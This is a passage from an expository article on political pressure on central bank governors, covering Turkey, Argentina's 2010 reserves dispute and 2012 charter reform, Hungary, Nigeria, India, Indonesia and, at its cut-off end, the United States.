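Karahan, who became governor on 3 February 2024 and was still in office at the end of November 2026, is the longest-serving governor since Çetinkaya. He kept his job after the bank raised its policy rate from 42.5% to 46% in April 2025, when the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, had set off heavy selling of the lira. In 2026 the bank left the rate unchanged at five meetings in a row while it watched the effect of the Iran war on prices, then cut it to 36% in October, according to Gulf Times' *Turkish central bank raises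 inflation forecasts, pledges tight policy* (2026).

Inflation is far below its peak but has stopped falling. Xinhua's *Türkiye's annual inflation ticks up to 30.08 pct in Nov* (2026) put the official annual rate at 30.08% in November 2026, up for the second month in a row. The policy rate was about six points above inflation, compared with 22 points below in December 2021. Euronews' *Kasımda yıllık enflasyon* (2026) also reported ENAG's inflation estimate of 44.57%, which would mean the real policy rate was still negative.

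The bank has also raised its inflation forecasts. On 12 November it raised its forecast for the end of 2026 from 28% to 29.5%, having already raised it from 26% in August. It now expects 21% at the end of 2027, up from 15%, and 13.5% at the end of 2028, up from 9%. It raised its interim targets for those two years to match. Karahan said this did not signal easier policy. The lira was trading at about 50 to the dollar, around a sixth of its value in early September 2021.

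Karahan blames much of the delay on energy and freight costs. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's annual inflation at 30.08 percent* reported that the finance minister saw slower increases in rents and services as a sign that disinflation was continuing. But Karahan has acknowledged that inflation expectations improved less in 2026 than the bank had anticipated, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Central Bank to maintain tight policy, Karahan says*. One possible reason, based on the argument of Gürkaynak and colleagues, is that workers and firms setting wages and prices for the next year have to guess how long the president will tolerate high rates. In March 2021 he dismissed the governor two days after the bank raised its rate to 19%. If the four-year term from 2018 still applies, Karahan's will end in February 2028, about three months before the next scheduled presidential election.

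## Argentina: the fight over the reserves, 2010 to 2012

Unlike Turkey's dismissed governors, Martín Redrado, the governor of Argentina's central bank, fought his dismissal. When President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner dismissed him in January 2010, he went to court and was back at work the next day. They had quarrelled over $6.6 billion of the bank's foreign reserves, which Fernández wanted to use to pay government debts due that year. She had the money by 1 March, and in 2012 Congress changed the law to make such payments easier.

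### The charter in 2009

The bank's 1992 charter gave the governor a six-year term, made preserving the value of the currency the bank's main task and barred the executive from giving the bank orders, recommendations or instructions. The president could remove a governor for misconduct or for breaching the duties of a public official. These grounds were vaguer than the two in Turkey's Article 28, but Argentina had a second safeguard. Article 9 required the president to hear the advice of a congressional committee before removing a governor. The committee consisted of the president of the Senate and the chairs of several economic committees, and its advice was not binding.

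Under a separate law, described in the law firm Marval's *Use of the Central Bank reserves in Argentina* (2010), the central bank had to hold reserves worth 100% of the money base (the cash in circulation plus what commercial banks keep at the central bank). Anything above that was "freely available", but the government could use it only to pay international lenders such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and only if the payment did not affect the money supply. At the end of 2009 the bank held about $48 billion in reserves and the money base was worth roughly $32 billion, which left a surplus of about $16 billion.

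That exception itself came from an emergency decree. Argentina's president may legislate by decree when exceptional circumstances rule out the normal procedure, and the decree stays in force unless both houses of Congress reject it. Fernández's husband and predecessor, Néstor Kirchner, used this power in December 2005 to pay off the country's whole IMF debt of $9.5 billion from the reserves. Redrado, who was already governor, carried out the payment and said publicly that it had a neutral effect on the bank's balance sheet.

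### The decree of December 2009

Fernández issued a similar decree on 14 December 2009, four days after newly elected members took their seats in Congress, where her party no longer had a majority in the lower house. The decree, published in the official gazette as *Decreto Nº 2010/2009* (Boletín Oficial, 2009), created a "Bicentennial Fund" of $6.569 billion, about 14% of the reserves. Of this, $2.187 billion would go to international lenders and $4.382 billion to private bondholders. Fernández also rewrote the reserve law to allow payments on any national government debt, and dropped the condition about the money supply.

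In return, the bank would receive a ten-year Treasury bill that it could not sell. The bill would pay whatever the reserves earned, up to a ceiling one percentage point below LIBOR, which was then the standard rate for loans between banks. One-year LIBOR was about 1%, so the bill would pay almost nothing. The bank's charter restricted lending to the government, but Fernández declared in the decree that the restriction did not cover the bill.

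Her economic argument was reasonable. Reserves had grown almost sixfold since the start of 2003 and were earning less than 0.5% a year, far less than the government paid to borrow. Using some of them to retire debt would save interest, and visibly setting dollars aside for repayment would reassure creditors. According to World Finance's *Argentine president fires central bank chief*, the announcement added to a rally in Argentine bonds. The country owed $13 billion that year, and economists expected it to fall $2 billion to $7 billion short. In Turkey, fear of a market reaction gave central bank governors some protection, but bondholders had less reason to defend Redrado because the reserves would be used to pay them.

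### Redrado's refusal

Redrado did not transfer the money. One of his reasons, according to Marval, concerned the investors who had rejected Argentina's 2005 debt restructuring and were suing for full repayment in New York. Courts there generally protect a foreign central bank's assets from a government's creditors. But the protection could fail if Argentina used the reserves for commercial purposes, such as paying private bondholders, or if a judge decided that the bank was the government's "alter ego". Handing over $6.6 billion on the president's order, without a vote in Congress, would have helped the creditors prove that the bank was an alter ego.

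This also explains how he could defend the IMF payment but refuse this one. In 2005 Congress ratified the decree before any money moved, and the recipient was an international institution.

The government asked the central bank's president, Martín Redrado, to resign on 6 January 2010, and he refused. Fernández dismissed him by another emergency decree the next day. His term had about eight months left, but she could not wait for it to end because the debts fell due during 2010. The decree, signed by the whole cabinet, accused him of misconduct and of creating "a kind of anarchy", as MercoPress reported in *Mrs. Kirchner gets her way and will pay debts* (2010). It also ordered a criminal complaint against him. His deputy, Miguel Pesce, took over and said the bank should obey the decree on the reserves.

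Fernández had skipped the committee consultation that Article 9 required. Her decree exempted the dismissal from that step, and *Orden del Día Nº 117* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2010), a report by the congressional committee that reviews emergency decrees, sets out the reasons: Congress was in its summer recess, several Senate committees had not yet elected the chairs who had to take part, and the advice was not binding. Fernando de la Rúa, an earlier president, had also argued that the advice was not binding when he removed a governor in 2001, but he had heard the Article 9 committee first. Fernández's supporters acknowledged in their part of the report that an ally of de la Rúa had chaired that committee in 2001, while Fernández had no such ally. The chair in 2010 would be her vice president, Julio Cobos, who had broken with her in 2008.

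Her supporters also made the stronger argument that an emergency decree has the force of law until Congress rejects it, and that a central banker has no authority to decide which laws are constitutional or wise. If every official could do that, no law would be secure. But the charter forbade the executive to instruct the bank, and under this argument a president could get around the ban by putting the instruction in an emergency decree, a device leaders in other countries have also used. Redrado's defenders could add that the constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to arrange payment of the national debt.

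On 13 January, eight members of the reviewing committee signed an opinion that the dismissal was valid, and eight signed one that it was invalid because nothing had prevented Congress from dealing with the matter in the normal way. The deadlock favoured Fernández, since the decree would remain in force unless both houses voted against it.

### Reinstated, then locked out

On 8 January, the day after Redrado's dismissal, a federal judge, María José Sarmiento, suspended both decrees. He returned to his post that day, as Central Banking reported in *Redrado reinstated*.

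Redrado kept the post for two weeks. The rest of the sequence comes from a timeline in Euromoney's *The end of the Redrado era* (2010). On 22 January the government warned him not to re-enter the bank, and on 24 January police stopped him at the door. The Article 9 committee, which Fernández had tried to avoid, met on 26 January. Redrado at first refused to appear unless she revoked the dismissal, according to MercoPress' *Redrado conditions participation before congressional advisory committee* (2010), but he testified on 28 January. He resigned the next day, saying he had done his duty and the government was trying to take "the reserves of all Argentines". On 3 February the committee backed the dismissal. Fernández replaced him with Mercedes Marcó del Pont, an economist who was running the largest state-owned bank.

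The order protecting the reserves lasted longer than the one protecting the governor. Sarmiento had frozen the transfer until Congress considered it, an appeals court upheld the freeze, and it stayed in force while the government appealed to the Supreme Court. Such a freeze is easy to enforce when the people holding the money want to obey it. Keeping Redrado in office was harder because he needed access to the building and the cooperation of colleagues who had already accepted Pesce as his replacement.

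### The same sum by other decrees

On 1 March 2010 Fernández repealed the December decree, so the injunction that had frozen it no longer had any effect. The same day she issued two new decrees, printed in Boletín Oficial's *Primera sección* (2010). Decree 297 took $2.187 billion in reserves to pay international lenders, and Decree 298 took $4.382 billion to pay private bondholders, the same amounts as in the original fund. The economy ministry also opened the accounts and issued the Treasury bills that day. The central bank, now led by Marcó del Pont, no longer resisted.

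The new decrees were drafted more carefully. Decree 297 was an ordinary decree that relied on the rule Congress had ratified in 2005, so it was much harder to challenge. Only the payments to bondholders still needed emergency powers. The March Treasury bills counted towards the borrowing that Congress had authorised in the budget, whereas Fernández had exempted the December bill. She also set up a committee of 16 legislators to monitor the payments to bondholders.

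The courts delayed the transfer by just over seven weeks and won Congress a slightly larger role. They also made Fernández defend her dismissal of Redrado before the committee she had bypassed. But the judges ruled on whether she had followed the proper procedure, which left the government free to try a different one. The courts also could not ensure that the central bank had a governor who would keep refusing to transfer the reserves.

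In the March decrees Fernández complained that judges had intruded on a political matter and that the delay had harmed the country. As evidence she cited Argentina's country-risk index, which measures the extra interest investors demand to hold its bonds. The index had fallen from 1,062 points in June 2009 to 660 at the end of December, which she credited to the fund, then risen to 826 by late February, which she blamed on the lawsuits. But the fund had existed for only the last two weeks of that six-month fall, and the later rise coincided with the Greek debt crisis, which she herself mentioned in Decree 298 as a reason for urgency.

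### The charter reform of March 2012

Fernández had worked around the central bank's charter, but after she won re-election in October 2011, with majorities in both houses, she could change it. The lower house approved her bill by 142 votes to 84, and the Senate passed it in March 2012 as Law 26,739. The law made three main changes.

The bank, which previously had a single main task, now had to promote monetary stability, financial stability, employment and economic development with social equity, "within the framework of the policies established by the national government".

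Congress also raised the limit on short-term loans to the Treasury. The bank could already lend up to 12% of the money base plus 10% of the government's cash revenue over the past year. The new law let it lend another 10% of revenue in exceptional circumstances, after legislators doubled this extra allowance to 10% at the last moment. If the money base were 200 billion pesos and revenue were 400 billion, the ceiling would rise from 64 billion to 104 billion.

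The third change ended the rule tying reserves to the money base. The bank's board would now decide how much it needed to hold in reserves, and the rest became available for debt payments. By early 2012 the money base had grown to about the value of the reserves, so the old rule would have left little or nothing to spend.

Congress did not change the rules on removing a governor, and it kept the ban on instructions from the executive (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2012). But the executive had little need to give instructions, because the bank had to work within the government's policies.

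### The case for a wider mandate

The government argued that a central bank in a developing country should promote jobs and growth as well as stable prices. Marcó del Pont, who defended the bill publicly, saw the 1992 charter as a product of free-market thinking that the 2008 financial crisis had discredited. On this view, a bank that is concerned only with inflation will tolerate unemployment it could have prevented and do nothing to steer credit towards firms that want to invest.

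Much of this is mainstream. The US Federal Reserve must by law pursue maximum employment alongside stable prices. Even Rogoff's ideal central banker puts only finite weight on inflation. And if central banks are unavoidably political, as Fernández-Albertos argues, elected politicians have a fair claim to set their goals.

President Javier Milei's government set out the main objections to the 2012 reform when it asked Congress to reverse it, in *Reforma de la Carta Orgánica del Banco Central de la República Argentina* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026). The government argued first that nobody can hold a bank to account for conflicting goals, since the bank can always point to the one it met. Second, it argued that monetary policy can achieve only price stability, and third, that the 2012 wording put the government's priorities above the bank's own judgement. The second objection goes too far,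 because monetary policy can affect employment for a while. The third is the most damaging. The United States gives its central bank several goals but lets the bank decide how to balance them, whereas Argentina's law left that decision to the government and also gave it easier access to the bank's money.

In March 2012, Marcó del Pont also denied that printing money causes inflation. Her view, like Erdoğan's belief about interest rates, removes much of the reason for limiting what a government can take from its central bank.

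### Money and prices after 2012

The money base grew by more than a third in 2012 and by more than a fifth in 2013, partly because the bank was creating pesos for the Treasury. It lent some of these pesos to the Treasury and paid others as profits, which its dollar-denominated Treasury bills inflated. Suppose the bank holds a bill for $10 billion and the price of a dollar rises from 5 pesos to 8. The bill's value rises from 50 billion pesos to 80 billion, so the bank records a profit of 30 billion, although it has not sold the bill or received any payment. It then creates 30 billion pesos and pays them to the Treasury. A falling peso therefore led to more monetary financing, which tended to weaken the peso further.

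Inflation is harder to establish, because the government took control of the statistics agency's price index in 2007. Official inflation was about 11% in both 2012 and 2013. The government fined private economists who published higher estimates, so opposition members of Congress, whose immunity protected them, began announcing the average of those estimates. That average was about 23% for 2011, 26% for 2012 and 28% for 2013, and rose to nearly 40% in 2014 after a sharp devaluation. The IMF censured Argentina over its data in February 2013.

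Inflation was above 20% before the reform, by private estimates, and climbed gradually afterwards. This fits the view that monetary financing pushed prices up, but it does not show how much the new charter contributed, since Fernández had already been drawing on the bank for two years under the old one. The effect on the reserves is clearer, as they fell from about $48 billion at the end of 2009 to around $25 billion when she left office in December 2015, even though the government had restricted dollar purchases since 2011.

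Later governments used the same powers. Poder Ejecutivo Nacional lists more than a dozen decrees and resolutions after 2010 that took reserves in exchange for Treasury bills or similar paper. It puts the bank's holdings of unsellable bills at $69.4 billion by April 2025, more than ten times the sum Redrado had refused to transfer. In 2017 President Mauricio Macri, an opponent of Fernández, removed Pedro Biscay, a director her government had appointed, two years before his term ended, again citing misconduct and breach of duty. Macri did wait for the committee's advice, then issued the decree within hours, according to La Nación's *El Gobierno removió por decreto al último director kirchnerista del BCRA*.

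Congress reversed much of the 2012 reform on 26 November 2026. According to La Arena's *Diputados convirtió en ley la reforma del Banco Central* (2026), the new law restores the single goal of preserving the currency's value and bans both loans to the Treasury and the unsellable bills. Left-wing deputies objected that it lets the bank pledge its reserves as collateral for foreign loans. Removing a director will now require an absolute majority in the Senate. Milei had wanted to require two-thirds of both houses, but the Senate weakened the clause. Ninety-nine opposition deputies then abstained instead of voting no, to prevent his allies from reviving the original version.

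One of Milei's deputies, Mercedes Llano, said that a president with his convictions might not need such a law, but that nobody could count on his successors to share them. Those successors could repeal it with an ordinary majority in Congress, which Fernández had in 2012.

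## Ways round a ban on dismissal: Hungary, Nigeria, India and Indonesia

Fernández dismissed Redrado by a decree that he could challenge in court. Other governments have gained influence over a central bank without formally dismissing its head, so the rules on dismissal never applied. In Indonesia, the most recent case, it is still unclear whether the government had anything to do with the governor's departure.

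| Governor | When the law allowed dismissal | How the governor left | Term remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| András Simor, Hungary | For serious misconduct, or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job | Term expired, March 2013 | None |
| Lamido Sanusi, Nigeria | With the support of two-thirds of the Senate | Suspended, February 2014 | Over three months |
| Godwin Emefiele, Nigeria | With the support of two-thirds of the Senate | Suspended, June 2023, then resigned | About a year |
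| Urjit Patel, India | Whenever the government chose | Resigned, December 2018 | Nearly nine months |
| Perry Warjiyo, Indonesia | For a crime, bankruptcy, long absence or incapacity, until a 2026 law that may have widened the grounds | Resigned, July 2026 | Nearly two years |

### Hungary: outvoting the governor, then waiting

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010, enough to change any national law, including the constitution. András Simor, who had become central bank governor under a Socialist prime minister, had almost three years of his six-year term left. Fidesz politicians told him to resign, citing investments he had held through a company in Cyprus, but he refused. Orbán's majority could not change the European Union treaties, which protect governors from dismissal. A governor who is dismissed can also appeal to the EU's Court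 of Justice.

Parliament first cut Simor's pay by three-quarters, by capping public salaries in 2010 at 2 million forints a month, about $9,000. The government presented the cap, which applied to senior officials across the public sector, as fair in a time of austerity. The European Central Bank (ECB) objected that a pay cut in the middle of a term could serve as political pressure. Any such pressure on Simor was weak, because he had made his money in investment banking and could afford to stay.

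The next change was more effective. A council of seven set interest rates: Simor, his two deputies and four outside members. Simor had the right to nominate two of the outside members, but in December 2010 parliament took over the choice of all four, shortly before the sitting members' terms ended in March 2011. Fidesz could then fill four of the seven seats without dismissing anyone or enlarging the council. The government could reasonably defend the change, since elected politicians choose or confirm rate-setters in many democracies, and a governor who picks colleagues may pick people who never disagree.

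At first the new members did not do what Orbán wanted. In late 2011, as the forint fell, the council raised the policy rate from 6% to 7%. But in August 2012 the four outsiders outvoted Simor and his deputies to cut it, although inflation was about 6%, twice the bank's target. The council then cut the rate by a quarter of a point every month, with Simor announcing cuts he opposed, and it was down to 5.25% when he left office.

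Parliament had meanwhile passed a new central bank act on 30 December 2011. The act allowed for a third deputy governor and two more council members, let a government representative attend council meetings and required the bank to send the government the agenda in advance. A separate constitutional provision allowed the bank and the financial regulator to merge. The head of the merged body would have outranked Simor, who could then have lost control of the bank without losing his post.

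This time outsiders had some leverage, because Hungary was asking the IMF and the EU for a credit line. Their negotiators had broken off talks in mid-December over the draft act, and the ECB complained that it had not had proper time to comment. In early January 2012 the forint fell to a record low of about 324 to the euro. The European Commission opened legal proceedings that month. It objected to the government's presence at council meetings, the advance agenda and the timing of the pay cut, and considered the act's dismissal rules open to political misuse. Orbán's government denied attacking the bank's independence and offered to amend the act. By July parliament had repealed the merger provision and withdrawn the rules on attendance and the agenda, and the Commission dropped the case.

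The international pressure changed the law but not the council's majority. Parliament had validly appointed the four outside members, and their fixed terms now protected them just as Simor's protected him. Their first rate cut came the month after the Commission dropped its case. The leverage also faded as European markets calmed. Hungary borrowed from private investors in early 2013 and never took the IMF's money.

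Simor's term ended in March 2013, and Orbán replaced him with György Matolcsy, the economy minister and a close ally. The appointment broke no rule, but one of Simor's deputies, Júlia Király, resigned in protest within weeks. That autumn parliament merged the bank with the regulator after all, now that Matolcsy would run both. By waiting for Simor's term to end, Orbán gained the control over the bank that the Commission and the IMF had stopped him from taking in 2012.

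Matolcsy's council cut the policy rate to 2.1% by July 2014 and 0.9% by May 2016. Inflation fell to around zero in 2014, helped by cheaper energy, so the government could argue that Simor had kept rates too high. But inflation passed 25% in January 2023, the highest rate in the EU. By then Matolcsy's bank had raised its main effective rate to 18%, and he was saying publicly that the government's price caps had made inflation worse. Turkey's Uysal had also turned to higher rates when the currency fell, so appointing an ally does not guarantee a compliant central bank.

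Under Matolcsy, the bank also gave about 250 billion forints (then roughly €800 million) in 2013 and 2014 to foundations it had set up to promote economics teaching. Much of this money came from profits on foreign currency. The foundations bought government bonds, which led the ECB to raise concerns about monetary financing. In 2016 Fidesz legislators voted to keep the foundations' records secret, arguing that the money was no longer public once the bank had given it away. The Constitutional Court struck the law down, and journalists who read the records reported contracts with people close to Matolcsy.

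The State Audit Office published its findings in March 2025, the month Matolcsy's second term ended. It reported that the main foundation had placed several hundred billion forints with a company that made risky investments under poor supervision, and it filed a criminal complaint. Matolcsy has denied wrongdoing. The case concerns possible misuse of public money, but his appointment had put an ally of the government in charge of interest rates as well as that money.

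### Nigeria: suspending the governor

Nigeria's Central Bank Act of 2007 makes it harder to dismiss the governor than Argentina's charter did. To do so, the president needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, or 73 of its 109 members. But the act has no rule on suspending a governor.

Sanusi, who became governor in June 2009, wrote to President Goodluck Jonathan in September 2013 that the state oil company had failed to hand over $49.8 billion in oil revenue. The letter leaked in December. After comparing records with the oil company, Sanusi lowered the figure to about $12 billion, but in February 2014 he told a Senate committee that $20 billion was missing. Jonathan suspended him on 20 February, while Sanusi was at a meeting in Niger. Sanusi had already said he would leave when his term ended in June.

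Jonathan's office accused Sanusi of "financial recklessness and misconduct", citing a report from the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates accounting. The allegations included irregular contracts and donations unrelated to the bank's work. The government argued that a power to appoint someone normally includes a power to suspend them, as Nigeria's Interpretation Act provides, and that Sanusi had not been removed because he was still formally the governor. There is also a practical case for suspension, since an official suspected of misspending should not control the accounts during the investigation.

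The suspension had no time limit, which weakens this argument. If a governor has 100 days left, suspending them for 100 days has the same effect as removing them, but without the 73 Senate votes that removal requires. The general rule on suspension also does not apply where a more specific law implies otherwise, as the two-thirds requirement arguably does. The timing counts against Jonathan too. The Financial Reporting Council had completed its report by mid-2013, but he acted on it only after Sanusi had gone to the Senate about the missing money.

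Sanusi sued, but in May 2014 the Federal High Court declined to hear the case, ruling that employment disputes belonged in a different court. His term expired about two weeks later, before any court had decided whether a president may suspend a governor. The Senate had by then confirmed Emefiele, a commercial banker, as his successor. Senators voted only on that appointment, which did not require the two-thirds majority needed to remove a governor.

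The naira fell to a record low on the day of the suspension, and Nigeria's foreign-exchange market briefly stopped trading. Sanusi's central claim was partly right. The accounting firm PwC, which the government hired to examine the oil company's books, concluded that the company owed the state at least $1.48 billion. This was far less than the $20 billion Sanusi had claimed, but PwC did not get all the records it wanted, and much of the gap depended on whether the company was entitled to deduct fuel subsidies and its own costs.

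President Bola Tinubu suspended Emefiele in the same way on 9 June 2023, eleven days after taking office. He cited an investigation of the governor's office and planned reforms of the financial sector. The security service arrested Emefiele the next day. Prosecutors first charged him with illegally possessing a gun, then dropped that charge and accused him of fraud in awarding contracts, which he denied. Emefiele resigned in August, and Olayemi Cardoso, a former Citibank executive, took over in September.

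Sanusi had accused the government of losing money, whereas Emefiele's critics thought he had been too accommodating to it. The law lets the bank lend the government no more than 5% of the previous year's revenue in any year. Under Emefiele, the outstanding loans exceeded 22 trillion naira, about $50 billion. He had also explored running for president while governor, and his replacement of old banknotes had caused a severe cash shortage before the 2023 election.

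Investors welcomed Emefiele's departure. Within a week the bank stopped defending the official exchange rate, and the naira lost almost 30% of its official value in a day. Shares rose because investors had been waiting for this change, so the market reaction gave Tinubu no reason to hesitate. Emefiele was so unpopular that Tinubu might have won a Senate vote to remove him, and the newly elected Senate was due to meet four days after his departure. But Tinubu didn't ask for a vote, and Jonathan had already shown that a president could do without one.

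### India: a power that nobody had used

The governor of India's central bank has no legal protection against dismissal. Under the Reserve Bank of India Act of 1934, the government can remove the governor without giving a reason and chooses the length of each term, up to five years. Section 7 also lets the government, after consulting the governor, give the bank directions that it considers necessary in the public interest. No government had ever used section 7. Any independence the bank had came from custom and from the expectation that markets would react badly if a government overrode it.

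Patel became governor in September 2016 with a three-year term. By 2018 he was in conflict with Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government over two main issues, the first of which was bank regulation. The Reserve Bank had restricted lending by 11 of the country's 21 state-owned banks, which had many bad loans, and it required banks to act as soon as a large borrower missed a payment. The finance ministry thought these rules were leaving small firms short of credit ahead of the general election in spring 2019.

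The other issue was the bank's reserves, which stood at about 9.6 trillion rupees, or roughly $130 billion. The finance ministry argued that the bank held far more capital for its size than most central banks, and that the government, as its owner, could put the surplus to better use. But almost 7 trillion rupees of this was gains on gold and foreign currency that the bank had not sold. A central bank has to create money to pay out such gains, as Argentina's did when its dollar-denominated Treasury bills rose in value in pesos. Indian newspapers reported that the ministry wanted 3.6 trillion rupees. A senior official denied this and said the government only wanted to agree on how much capital the bank should hold.

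In October 2018, according to press reports, the ministry wrote to Patel to begin the consultation that section 7 requires before the government can give the bank a direction. Viral Acharya, the deputy governor for monetary policy, responded with a speech on 26 October. He opened with Redrado's resignation in Argentina and the $6.6 billion that Fernández had wanted, and warned that governments that do not respect central bank independence will sooner or later "incur the wrath of financial markets". The ministry replied that it respected the bank's autonomy within the framework of the act, and that extensive consultations with the bank were normal.

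Section 7 was more useful to the government as a threat than it would have been if used. A direction would have been the first in the bank's history and might have led Patel to resign in protest, with the government clearly responsible. A request for consultation carried less risk, and it showed Patel that the government could overrule him if he did not compromise. The government also had influence through the bank's board, because it appoints most of the members. In August 2018 it had appointed S. Gurumurthy, a prominent critic of the bank's policies. Boards had traditionally advised governors and left decisions to them, but this one met for nine hours on 19 November and agreed to set up a committee on the reserves and to review the lending restrictions.

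Patel resigned on 10 December, citing "personal reasons". The next day the government appointed Shaktikanta Das, a retired finance ministry official who had publicly defended Modi's sudden withdrawal of most banknotes in 2016. The rupee opened about 1.5% lower but recovered part of the loss during the day, and the main share index closed higher. Acharya's warning about markets did not come true, at least in the short term.

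The bank's policies changed within months. It lifted lending restrictions on three of the state-owned banks in January 2019, cut its policy rate in February and paid the government an interim dividend of 280 billion rupees before the election. In August it transferred a record 1.76 trillion rupees for the year, compared with 500 billion the year before. Acharya resigned that summer, six months before his term ended.

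Some of these decisions would have been defensible under any governor. Inflation was between 2% and 3% when Das cut rates, well below the 4% target. The expert committee on the reserves, led by the former governor Bimal Jalan, rejected paying out unrealised gains. Only about 526 billion rupees of the August transfer came from reducing the bank's buffers, and the rest was the year's surplus. The committee had recommended a main risk buffer of between 5.5% and 6.5% of the bank's balance sheet, and the board chose the bottom of that range.

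Political pressure is better documented in this case than in most resignations, because several participants later described it. Patel wrote in a 2020 book that he had disagreed with the government over its retreat from strict bankruptcy rules. Acharya wrote in 2023 that officials had wanted 2 to 3 trillion rupees from the bank for spending before the election. Subhash Chandra Garg, the ministry official who dealt with the bank, sided with the government but recalled in a memoir that Modi had compared Patel to a snake sitting on a hoard of money. None of them reported an order to resign. Patel left after the government had made it harder for him to do the job in the way he thought right.

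### Indonesia: a wider mandate and an unexplained resignation

Indonesia gave its central bank legal independence in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis and the fall of President Suharto. The law's preamble states that a stable rupiah requires an independent central bank (reprinted in Bank Indonesia, 2023). Under Article 48, a board member could lose the post early only for reasons such as a crime, bankruptcy, long unexplained absence or permanent incapacity.

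President Prabowo Subianto took office in October 2024 and promised to raise economic growth to 8% a year by 2029. In September 2025 Bank Indonesia agreed to help pay the interest on government debt that financed his housing and village cooperative programmes. The bank and the finance ministry would each pay half of the interest left after deducting what the government earned on related deposits. This is a form of monetary financing, though a small one compared with the bank's purchases of government bonds that year. Bank Indonesia said the arrangement was consistent with its duty to keep prices and the currency stable. It had supported the budget on a much larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, but there was no comparable emergency in 2025.

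Prabowo's nephew also joined the bank's board. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee chose Thomas Djiwandono, then deputy finance minister, to replace a deputy governor who had resigned early. The committee decided about ten minutes after his hearing ended, according to VOI's *Thomas Djiwandono Officially Becomes Deputy Governor of BI*. He has one vote among several, so his appointment alone did not give the president control of interest rates.

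The larger change was a new financial law, which parliament passed on 4 June 2026. Until then the bank's main tasks had been to stabilise the rupiah and control inflation, "within the framework of supporting sustainable economic growth", as The Jakarta Post's *Expanded mandate may leave BI with conflicting targets* (2025) noted when legislators were still working on the draft. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia Overhauls Its Financial Sector* (2026), a law firm's guide to the final text, describes three changes that affect the bank:

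- it must design its policies to create conditions that favour business growth and job creation;
- it must agree parts of its budget with parliament in closed meetings, including the parts for monetary policy;
- parliamentary committees will evaluate its performance and issue recommendations that are binding.

Siswanto (2026), in *UU P2SK Perluas Pengawasan DPR terhadap Bank Indonesia*, reported that parliament's approval would now also cover the bank's operating expenses.

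The government and its allies defended the wider mandate by pointing out that the US Federal Reserve also has an employment goal. Mukhamad Misbakhun, who chairs the parliamentary finance committee, said that other central banks had discussed the idea and that good-quality growth creates jobs (Ghifari 2026, *BI loses independence, gets job creation mandate*). Bank Indonesia said that it supported the law and had commented on the drafts (Suroyo 2026, *Indonesia's central bank to prepare regulations reflecting wider mandate*).

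As with Argentina's 2012 reform, the comparison with the Federal Reserve fails because the two differ in who decides how to pursue the goals. A binding recommendation could amount to an instruction, depending on what legislators put in it. The Star's *Indonesia passes sweeping bill expanding central bank role to spur growth* (2026) reported that Prabowo's coalition controls more than 80% of parliament. Parliament is therefore unlikely to use this power against his wishes, or to refuse if he wants it used.

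The law's effect on the governor's protection against dismissal is less clear. The day before the vote, the finance minister, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa, told legislators that the bill contained a new mechanism for removing members of the bank's board but gave no details, according to Miami Herald's *Indonesia passes bill expanding central bank role to spur growth* (2026). Infobank's *Amended P2SK Law*, an editorial in a banking magazine, stated that parliament could now propose dismissing the governor and deputy governors. Rajah & Tann Asia's guide describes new dismissal rules for the deposit insurance agency but mentions none for the central bank. If Infobank is right, a governor who resisted the government had a much weaker legal position after June than before.

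The rupiah had fallen to 18,045 to the dollar on the day parliament passed the law, and it reached a record low of 18,190 four days later. Under Warjiyo, governor since 2018, the bank raised its policy rate by one percentage point between May and July, to 5.75%, which helped the currency but made 8% growth harder to achieve. Analysts cited in *Indonesian central banker's exit signals dilemma over rate policy, growth target* (Mukherji, 2026) said the increases had caused friction with the government. In the week before Warjiyo resigned, the bank surprised investors by leaving the rate unchanged and offering other incentives to attract foreign money.

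The government announced Perry Warjiyo's resignation early on Monday 27 July, before markets opened. Parliament's library dates the resignation to 25 July (DPR library, 2026), and Prabowo received the letter on the 26th, according to *Gubernur BI Perry Warjiyo Mengundurkan Diri, Pemerintah Akan Terbitkan Keppres* (Respati, 2026). The minister who made the announcement cited personal reasons and would not say what they were. Warjiyo's second term was due to run until 2028, according to *Indonesia's central bank governor resigns for personal reasons* (Xinhua, 2026).

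The rupiah barely moved, falling by as much as 0.14% in early trading, to 17,960 to the dollar. Shares dropped briefly before recovering (The Straits Times, *Indonesia central bank governor Perry Warjiyo steps down in surprise move*, 2026). By Tuesday the rupiah had weakened past 18,000 to the dollar, but it was still stronger than at its June low. The lira, by comparison, fell as much as 15% when markets opened after Ağbal's dismissal.

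One reason for the calm may be that an insider took over. Destry Damayanti, the senior deputy governor since 2019, became acting governor at once. An investment analyst had said investors would be suspicious if Prabowo's nephew got the job, but the president nominated only Destry. Parliament approved her unanimously on 1 September, and she took office the next day for a term ending in 2031, according to Xinhua's *Destry Damayanti sworn in as Indonesia's first female central bank governor* (2026). Analysts in The Straits Times' *Indonesia's Destry Damayanti wins parliament's backing as central bank chief* (2026) expected her to continue the bank's policies while keeping a good relationship with the government. She said stability would remain the priority and that working with other state agencies would not compromise the bank's independence.

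The evidence on whether the government pushed Warjiyo out is circumstantial. He left soon after parliament had widened the central bank's mandate and gained the power to bind the bank, while he was defending the currency in ways that made the president's growth target somewhat harder to reach. He reportedly gave no sign that he planned to leave until the Friday before. On the other hand, Prabowo replaced him with Warjiyo's own deputy, who had worked under him for seven years, an odd choice if the president wanted to break with Warjiyo's policies. In his first public statement after leaving, made on 1 September, Warjiyo did not complain. He said that the new leaders should strengthen the bank's mandate to ensure stability and support growth.

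A small market reaction doesn't show why a governor left, because investors react to what they expect the next governor to do. The phrase "personal reasons" doesn't show it either, since Patel used it too. The people involved in India's dispute took between two and five years to publish their accounts, and nobody has yet done so in Indonesia.

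## The United States: the attempts to remove Federal Reserve officials, 2025 and 2026

Unlike Patel and Warjiyo, who resigned, two central bankers in the United States stayed in office under pressure from President Donald Trump. In August 2025 Trump announced that he had fired Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, revealed that federal prosecutors were investigating him. Judges blocked both efforts. Cook was still in office in early December 2026, but the Supreme Court had left Trump free to try again to fire her, and he had begun to do so.

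### Seven governors and twelve votes

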